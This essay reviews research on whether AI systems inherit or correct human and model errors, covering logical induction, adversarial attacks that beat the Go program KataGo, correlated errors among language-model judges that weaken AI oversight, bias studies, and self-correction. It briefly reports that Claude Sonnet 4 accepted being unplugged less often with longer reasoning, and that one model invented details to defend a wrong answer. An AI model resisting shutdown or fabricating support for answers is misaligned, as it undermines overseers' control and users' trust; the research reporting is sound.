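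The number of outcomes also limits how well a reasoner can find its own errors. With 84 events in a group, a true frequency of 70% will typically show up as something between 65% and 75%, so a gap of 10 points between the forecast and the observed frequency is fairly good evidence of a real error. But if a fast machine checks 1,000 groups of that size in which all the forecasts are correct, about 45 will show a gap that large by chance, and adjusting those forecasts would make them worse. Checking more groups therefore requires more outcomes in each group, though the number needed grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups.

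Speed is still an advantage here. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that when the list is too long to go through one group at a time, finding a group with a gap can be as hard as a well-known problem in machine learning. A machine with a large archive and 1,000 times its creators' speed could search far more groups than they could, and by the halting argument, its corrections would accumulate. What it learned would apply to future drugs only if they resembled past ones. The procedure relies on this resemblance without justifying it, so it doesn't answer Hume.

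### Errors in beliefs about mathematics

In mathematics, a machine can produce the outcomes itself. The textbook rules of probability require a reasoner to be certain of everything its other certainties imply, so it should already know every digit of π. Real reasoners are uncertain about claims they haven't had time to work out. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for such uncertainty in the 2016 paper *Logical Induction*.

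"Logical Induction" describes a market in which a reasoner sets daily prices, between $0 and $1, for shares in mathematical claims. A share pays $1 if its claim is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the claim. Simple, fast programs trade at those prices, while a separate program keeps proving theorems that gradually settle what the shares are worth. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

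Suppose the reasoner gives a 20% chance to each claim of the form "this digit of π is a 7." A trader could sell one share in each claim for 20 cents and pay the buyer $1 if the digit is a 7. Over the first 1,000 decimal places it would receive $200 and pay out $95, because 95 of those digits are 7s. If the price stayed at 20 cents and 7s kept appearing about a tenth of the time, the trader's profits would grow without limit. It could cap its losses by waiting for proofs to settle old shares before selling new ones. To meet the standard, the reasoner has to lower its price towards 10 cents, and it can do this long before it can calculate the digits.

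Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the standard. Their program simulates a growing collection of traders, each with a limited budget. It sets each day's prices, which serve as its probabilities, so that the traders as a whole can gain almost nothing, whichever claims turn out to be true. Through computation alone, without new observations of the world, its probabilities converge and become coherent in the limit, and it learns to rely on reliable patterns before it can prove individual cases.

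A reasoner can correct its errors without approving of its critics. In the LessWrong discussion of Temple's views, one imaginary program accepted only ideas on blue paper, and running it faster would never have fixed that. In Garrabrant's market, where proofs settle the bets, a trader that bought every claim on blue paper would soon lose its budget, and one that exploited the reasoner's bias toward blue paper would profit until the prices changed. This makes logical induction probably the best theoretical support for the self-correction argument, at least for questions that proofs can settle. The researcher's copy could use something like it to improve its statistics, but not to discover whether a drug works.

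The theorem guarantees that errors of this kind eventually disappear, but it gives no useful limit on how long that takes. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, provided that a program can still compute the prices. A machine could therefore set absurd prices for its first trillion days and still satisfy every guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues' program is also far too slow for practical use, even if it ran 1,000 times faster. Patterns that no efficient trader can detect may remain in the prices permanently.

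### The faults that self-play missed

Superhuman Go programs are a practical test of self-correction because they have played millions of games against themselves, under rules that decide each result. One of them, KataGo, learns mostly by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

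The attacker won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and losing so many stones usually lost it the game. People could learn the method too. In February 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

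Game results are an outside check, and KataGo had received an enormous number of them. But in self-play both sides misjudged the rings in the same way, so neither had much incentive to create one and attack it. The results therefore tested KataGo's judgment thoroughly in the positions its own style of play produced, but very little in others. To beat KataGo, the attacker needed a different aim and a copy of KataGo to practise on, but not a better understanding of Go.

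Wang and colleagues also let KataGo search more. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo ran about 4,000 simulations per move. With 10 million per move, about 2,400 times as many, KataGo still lost about 70% of games. Extra search helps only when it reaches a position where the danger is obvious. Until then, KataGo scores positions with the network that misjudges the rings, and the search tends to favor lines of play that the network overrates.

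The fault was hard to fix even after people knew about it. KataGo's developers added positions with rings to its training, and it learned to defeat the original attacker. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it, over several rounds. The other replaced the usual kind of network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, in case the old architecture had caused the fault. Some of the repaired programs held up well against the attacks they had trained on, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring.

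## What machines trained on human judgments inherit

KataGo learned to misjudge rings mostly from its own games, not from people. Language models are a more direct test of the inheritance argument because they first learn to predict what people have written, a stage called pretraining. Developers then finetune them, training them further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Developers also train many recent models on problems whose answers a program can check, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from game results.

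Language models differ from people in more than speed. They learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and their memory and architecture differ from a brain's. Speed therefore may not explain why a model avoids a human error, and the errors it does make may not come from people. But experimenters can choose what a model learns from and then check which of its sources' mistakes it repeats.

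### How a copy can outplay the players it copies

A program trained only to imitate weak chess players can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and two others on games with caps of 1,300 and 1,500. They gave the models no rules, no view of the board and no reward for winning. The models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of roughly 1,500. At that level, the model capped at 1,000 should score more than 90% against the best players it had learned from.

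It played this well only at a low sampling temperature. A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, and the temperature τ controls how it picks one. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, 35% make one blunder and 25% make another. At a temperature of 1, the model copies those proportions and plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it plays the best move 46% of the time, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the study, practically always.

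At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator can't beat the best of its teachers. If three players find the best move 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, a model that imitates all three equally finds it 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved this limit for any group whose members all face the same positions. Near a temperature of 0, the model always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted. For the model capped at 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Much of the benefit came from a small number of positions, probably ones where many players blunder in different ways.

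The model capped at 1,500 did not rise above its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player is like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1,500 and 2,000. They found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the cap rose, which fits this explanation, though three models are too few to establish it. They stress that they have shown only that a model can remove errors, and offer no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

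### What a vote removes and what it entrenches

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a vote beats a single voter. Suppose n judges answer a yes-or-no question, where n is odd, and each has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of 3 judges is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

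Most subjects contain some questions that people usually get right and others that they usually get wrong. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of being right on 90% of an exam's questions, and a 40% chance on the other 10%, where a misconception is common. A single judge gets 42% of the exam wrong on average, while the majority vote of 101 judges gets only about 12% wrong. But the misconception questions account for 14% of a single judge's mistakes and 84% of the majority's. The majority gets those questions wrong 98% of the time, yet it looks more trustworthy than any one judge because it does so well on the rest.

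Voting works better when there are many possible answers, because the wrong votes may split. If 20 of 100 experts name the right country and the other 80 scatter their votes over dozens of countries, the right one still gets the most votes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a large network of facts, gave the people and places in it invented names, and simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. In one test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random errors in place of the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

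When non-experts share a misconception, Abreu and colleagues argue, a model can still learn the truth if people write mostly about what they know. In their simulation, an expert who is right about a fraction s of the facts in some area writes down each fact in that area with probability

αs + (1 − α)

Experts write about all areas equally when α is 0, and about each area in proportion to how well they know it when α is 1. With enough experts and α close to 1, the model was almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

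The condition is hard to meet when everyone else makes the same mistake. Suppose that one of 100 medical writers is a statistician who knows how often small trials give misleading results, and the other 99 trust such trials. If s is 1 for the statistician and 0 for the rest, then at α = 0.9 the training text contains about 10 mistaken statements for every correct one. Correct statements outnumber mistaken ones only when α exceeds about 0.99, which means nearly all of the 99 have to keep quiet.

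Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know where a composer was born, and another which country that town is in. A model trained on both experts' writings correctly named the composer's country in 34% of such cases, compared with about 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. When the model wrote out the connecting step, it was correct in over 60% of cases. This goes beyond voting, since none of the experts knew the answer. But if the experts are wrong about the composer's birthplace, the model will probably get the country wrong too.

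### Nine models and about two votes

Different language models tend to make errors on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 people had given. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If each model had kept its own error pattern but the errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%.

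Kohli measured how much the models' errors overlapped by their average correlation φ, which was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is then

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. As the number of models, k, grows, this figure approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a million models with the same average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

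People's answers were the standard, so these shared errors depart from human judgment rather than copy it. In about half of the mistakes on the 51 questions, the models wrongly reported a contradiction, although contradiction was the right answer to only 16.5% of all the questions. The models may have picked up this tendency from similar training methods or from text that the human judges would have read differently. The human majority may also have been mistaken on some of the questions.

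More capable models may share even more of their errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues compared 130 models and corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. Among pairs of similarly accurate models from different developers, the more accurate pairs overlapped more in their mistakes, even after this correction. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison cannot show whether the trend has continued.

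Goel and colleagues also asked models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the large Llama model got 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge without a key has to rely on its own beliefs, so it tends to accept errors it would have made. Recruiters similarly tend to favour candidates who resemble them.

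### Biases like ours, and biases unlike ours

Language models show many of the biases that psychologists have found in people, but not always to the same degree. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tested models on problems that have a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Among models that came before ChatGPT, larger ones gave the tempting answer more often, which is also the answer people tend to give. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided it and did better than the human participants.

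Other biases are stronger in models than in people. In a 2025 paper on moral decisions, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with samples of Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without finetuning and concluded that both biases probably came from finetuning models to be chatbots.

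Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, traced biases to an earlier stage, pretraining. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The model's score for that bias was the average difference between the two answers, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

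Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models with the same instructions, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the instructions. The average distance between two models' scores was about 12% greater when their pretraining differed than when it was the same, but only about 4% greater when their instructions differed. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, that other developers had finetuned.

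Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of instructions, but with a difference of 12%, other factors could still have had a large influence. The two main models differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each. All four models are small and old by current standards.

The result is compatible with Cheung and colleagues' finding, since finetuning may bring out a bias whose direction depends on pretraining. Before finetuning, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on several biases, and finetuning moved those scores in directions that depended largely on the pretrained model.

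Those directions sometimes differed. After each model's original finetuning, T5 scored 0.17 and OLMo −0.13 on a test of the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure gain compared with a gamble. On a test of whether believable conclusions make valid arguments more acceptable, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Both models had learned from human text, so if human text simply passed on human biases, both should have leaned the human way. OLMo's negative scores run opposite to the human biases, which makes them hard to call inherited, even if something in its training caused them.

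### Whether a strong student copies a weak teacher

To count how many errors a machine copies from its teachers, researchers need questions with known answers and a teacher who often gets them wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the teacher. They finetuned it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and finetuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also finetuned the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do, its ceiling. Their measure of success was

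(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy. If the teacher gets 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that merely copied its teacher would score 0.

Students almost always beat their teachers, though often not by much. On language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap to the smallest teacher. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

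The students did copy errors, since they agreed with their teachers on more questions than the teachers got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and a student agrees with it on 85%, the student must repeat the teacher's mistakes on at least 15% of questions, which is half of the teacher's mistakes. Students much larger than their teachers often improved early in training and then got worse, because they were learning to reproduce the teacher's errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them.

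Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On language tasks, when the smallest teacher trained the largest student, this raised the share of the gap that the student recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not help on every task, and it depends on the student having better answers of its own. If the medical researcher's copy were confident about small trials, rewarding its confidence would preserve the mistake.

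The larger students had better answers because they had learned more in pretraining, much of it from people. Burns and colleagues note that this may have made the task artificially easy. They also expect human errors to be a harder case. A model trained on billions of human judgments may easily predict what a person would say, including the mistakes, but it has had little training in predicting a small model's mistakes.

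Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved in a simplified setting that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and rely on its own broader pretraining for parts the teacher can't represent. Goel and colleagues found signs of both when they trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. They compared each teacher with a copy of the student finetuned on correct answers. On questions that only the copy got right, the student trained by the teacher was right 71.9% of the time. On questions that only the teacher got right, that student was right 42.2% of the time. Students gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own.

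Whether a student copies a particular error depends partly on whether it can represent it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked this out exactly for linear learners, a simple class that includes the fitting of straight lines. Imagine a teacher who estimates a drug's effect at each dose, and a student that can learn only straight lines. The teacher's error may include a tilt, such as overstating the effect more at higher doses, and a wiggle, which no straight line can follow. With plenty of labels, the student learns the tilt and filters out the wiggle. If I is the average squared error from the tilt, F is the average squared error from the wiggle, and A is the error left by the best straight line, then

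teacher's error = I + F

student's error = I + A

Let A be 2 and the teacher's error be 5. If the tilt accounts for 1 and the wiggle for 4, the student's error is 3, and it does better than its teacher. If the tilt accounts for 4 and the wiggle for 1, the student's error is 6, and it does worse. Li and Cai give an example with the same totals. Two equally accurate teachers can therefore pass on very different amounts of error. Large language models are not linear learners, so the equations are only a rough guide to how they behave. The equations suggest that a more flexible student could inherit more of its teacher's errors, because it can represent more of them. But in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students inherited fewer, presumably because their pretraining gave them something better to rely on.

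According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a teacher's poor accuracy and poor calibration both limit the student, and training the student for too long makes it fit the teacher's mistakes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers teachers that had seen few examples from a minority group. A student with enough labels still improved on such a teacher if the group was as rare in the questions the teacher labelled as in the teacher's own training data. The improvement shrank, and could disappear, as the two proportions moved apart. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes predicting from a teacher model's internal activity which of its labels are correct, so that the student can learn when to trust them.

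### Inherited errors, averaged errors and new ones

The best guide to which mistakes a model will inherit is usually how those mistakes are distributed among its teachers. Mistakes in different directions tend to disappear, as they did in the chess models, but a mistake that most teachers share tends to survive unless the people who know better write more about the subject or the model has learned better from another source. The lean towards "no" seems to be a product of training, since people did not show it. The reversed certainty effect in OLMo probably is too, though one small model is weak evidence.

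The claim that a machine can only match its designers is therefore false if a machine that learns from many people is compared with any one of them, but more plausible if it is compared with the whole group. A thousand weak chess players who voted on every move could play about as well as a model that had learned to predict their votes, though far more slowly. The model that combined facts from different experts did more than count votes, but it still relied on the experts' collective knowledge.

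A model trained on the medical literature would probably avoid the researcher's careless mistakes, because other authors make different ones. But if most medical authors share her excessive trust in small trials, the model will learn it as the standard view.

Comparing the teachers with one another would not reveal the mistake. Suppose three of them estimate that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10, 12 and 14 points. Their errors are −2, 0 and 2 if the true figure is 12, and 4, 6 and 8 if it is 6, but they disagree by the same amounts in both cases. Li and Cai proved that such disagreements can't reveal an error all the teachers share, however many questions they label, and that the shared error can change which teacher a student should trust most. Choosing between teachers therefore requires some correct labels. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number required depends on how many teachers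 there are and how their errors differ, not on how complex the student is.

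## What extra computation does to the errors of current models

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, but the amount of computation it uses on a question can vary greatly. Researchers can therefore give the same model more inference compute and see which of its mistakes disappear. This is the closest available experiment to speeding up a mind without changing its methods or beliefs. One important difference is that the copied researcher can learn from a thousand years of thought, whereas a model with fixed parameters keeps nothing from one question to the next except what it or its operators write down.

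A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Users can give it extra computation to reason for longer by allowing it more tokens (words or pieces of words) for these steps. They can also have it generate many separate answers, then choose one by vote or use a checker to pick out a correct one.

A vote among a model's attempts picks the right answer only if that answer is the most common one, whereas a reliable checker can find it even if it appears only once. Suppose a model gets a maths problem right in 10% of its attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 60%. A vote among 50 attempts will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. A reliable checker given the same 50 attempts will find a right answer about 99.5% of the time, because the chance that all 50 are wrong is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

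### Gains in mathematics

Extra computation has helped most clearly where software can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most difficult and interesting. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a separate program checks the result.

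A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures when given one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, which solved 5 across all attempts at a cost of over $220,000. The first run cost roughly $20,000, so about eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions.

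Besides using more computation in the further attempts, Epoch AI varied the software and tools around the model and tried some conjectures more often than others. A mistake in the first run provides cleaner evidence of the effect of computation. As Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the testing software charged Astra's work at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high, so attempts could continue well past the $300 budget. In that run, Astra disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture that if the subsets of n positive whole numbers all have different sums, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The true cost was $405, so Epoch AI left the solution out of the score. The setup was the same as for every other conjecture, so the extra spending probably made the difference.

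Astra's solutions to the other two additional conjectures cost $363 and $617, and it found each in only one of three attempts. By contrast, it succeeded in all ten of its attempts at the two conjectures it had solved within the budget. It failed in all 172 of its attempts at another 56 conjectures. But by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number solved by anyone had risen to 17, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Within two months, therefore, others had solved some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve at these prices.

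First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems using human referees, found a similar pattern in October. Astra on its own solved 7 of 10 problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved 9 but cost $1,888, about 52 times as much. In the previous round, ProofCouncil had solved 7 of 10 different problems for $3,200. If the two sets were about equally hard, Astra, a newer model, matched the earlier ProofCouncil on its own for about a ninetieth of the cost.

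### Biases at different reasoning lengths

The results are less encouraging for questions of judgment. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 management decisions covering six biases. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a number that might act as an anchor. The bias score is the shift in a model's average choice between the two versions, divided by the range of the answer scale. It is positive if the shift is in the direction people tend to shift. For example, if an anchor moves the average from 4 to 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, the score is 1.2/6, or 0.2.

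Kraishan set ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many tokens the models actually used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 under the highest ceiling. GPT-5.1 used about 117 under every ceiling above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest one. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens. Reasoning models had slightly larger biases than similar models that answered without reasoning, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

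Anchoring was the only bias that clearly ran in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163. The framing effect, in which people's willingness to gamble depends on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses, was reversed in the models, at −0.336. Kraishan counts a reversed bias as an error too. That seems right for framing, because the wording shouldn't matter in either direction. It is more doubtful for loss aversion, because, as Kraishan notes, the models gave the answers that would maximise expected value.

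More reasoning did not weaken the anchor's effect over the lengths tested in this experiment, as it should have if models adjusted away from an anchor step by step, the way Lieder and Griffiths suppose people do. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but only by 0.015 on average, and five questions are too few to rule out chance. The longest reasoning averaged about 3,400 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about what hours of reasoning would do.

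*Value Leakage* (2026) studied a different bias, the pull of a model's own values on its estimates, and found that longer reasoning went with less bias in most of the models tested. In Claude Opus 4.7, this was true for 8 of 9 questions. But most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that was bad by their values, much as someone might weigh themselves again only when they dislike the first reading. The longer attempts would then include more of the unwelcome estimates, and would look less biased on average even if the extra reasoning had corrected nothing. To rule this out, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves.

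### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models at set reasoning lengths, on tasks designed to expose harm from longer reasoning. In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and has to count the fruits. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the irrelevant text was probabilities, and to about 80% when it was code. With longer reasoning, OpenAI's o3 was steadier than Claude Opus 4 on the probability version and improved on the code version.

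In another version, the question resembled a famous puzzle. One text mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and the models had to say how many rooms there were. They often recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution, although the answer was 1. When the researchers added more distractions, o3 did better, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

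A more realistic task was to predict 500 students' grades from their habits. Study time correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Some other models showed no clear trend, and one improved. When the researchers included examples of other students with their grades, the predictions became more accurate and, for most models, the decline disappeared. Without data, a story about tired and anxious students can seem more convincing the longer one develops it. Claude Opus 4's decline is a small real case of R(c, d) falling as computation c rises and data d stays fixed.

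The evidence from logic puzzles is harder to interpret. When researchers set the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning lengthened. When models chose their own length, longer attempts tended to be less accurate, but a model may reason for longer because its attempt has already gone wrong. The researchers also asked models how they felt about someone unplugging them. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted this fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. These questions have no correct answer, so the changes don't show that either model became more or less rational.

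Gema and colleagues found no such harm from more reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Their results refute the claim that more reasoning always helps, but don't show how often it hurts in ordinary use.

Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, at first expressed uncertainty about a factual question. As it continued reasoning, it kept returning to one wrong answer, invented details to support it and became more confident. More thinking cannot recover a fact that a model never learned, so the model should have said that it didn't know.

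Training can change these patterns. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained model's accuracy on questions about sound fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. So whether extra thinking helps depends partly on how well a reasoner has learned to use it.

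### Correcting answers without an outside check

Studies in 2023 usually found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models struggled to improve an answer by reconsidering it without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. They did better when they could run their code or use a calculator or search engine. The main obstacle seemed to be finding the mistake. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models could often repair a faulty argument once they were shown where the fault was.

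Self-correction should work best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding two factors of a large number can take a very long search, but checking them takes one multiplication. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a generation–verification gap for such cases. There is a gap if the chance that a checker picks a right answer from several attempts is higher than the chance that a single answer is right. If a model is right 40% of the time and picks a right answer from ten attempts 60% of the time, it can use its own choices to improve.

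The gap doesn't always exist. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites evidence that it depends on how hard the problem is and how capable the answering and checking models are. Models also tend to favour their own answers.

Sometimes a model knows enough to correct an error but doesn't start checking. To measure this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake either into a user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer. The blind spot is

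1 − (accuracy after its own error)/(accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's mistake and 21% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that were not trained to reason at length.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, most of which are polished answers without false starts. Training one small model on 5,306 examples with many corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which are trained on many such examples, had little or no blind spot.

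These figures come from planted errors, and a model's own errors are harder to catch. When Tsui showed models their own actual mistakes but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to catch the rest, in which case a reminder to check would not have helped.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to revise their answers with no new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Instructions that pushed models harder to change their answers did more harm than good.

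Let A be a model's accuracy before revision, r the share of its wrong answers that it repairs, and h the share of its right answers that it spoils. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − A)r − Ah

When a small Llama model revised its answers to school arithmetic problems, it repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points from a starting level of 17.4%. At the same rates of repair and spoiling, a model that started at 90% would lose about 14 points, and revision would help only models that start below about 65%. A more accurate reasoner has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil, so it has to be much more careful about changing its answers.

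The remaining mistakes may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, because their errors are deeper. But *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with at least 12 billion parameters made better use of feedback from their own checking than small models, which often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

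Recent reasoning models are much better than the models of 2023 at catching their own slips as they work. The evidence on whether reviewing their finished answers improves them is still mixed, and most of it comes from models much weaker than the best of 2026.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's range

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach an answer a program can verify. Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model solve new kinds of problems or only makes it quicker to solve those it already could.

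They usually measure a model's range by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, the trained model solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. Their average pass@k is:

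| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 20 | 61% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with a single attempt, but its range has narrowed.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but base models solved more when allowed many. The base models also already produced the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new kinds of reasoning.

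Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wide mix of tasks that included logic puzzles. It beat its base model even when both had many attempts, and it solved some problems that the base model had failed every time. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. The two results are compatible if short training on familiar subjects mainly makes existing skills more reliable, while longer training on unfamiliar subjects can add new skills.

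*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sides with *ProRL* and argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the training follows a curriculum. A result from *On the Generalization Gap* suggests a limit when a model has to judge its own attempts. The task was Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. A model with 4 billion parameters got better at puzzles with two or three people by training on its own judgments, but it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight people without correct answers from outside.

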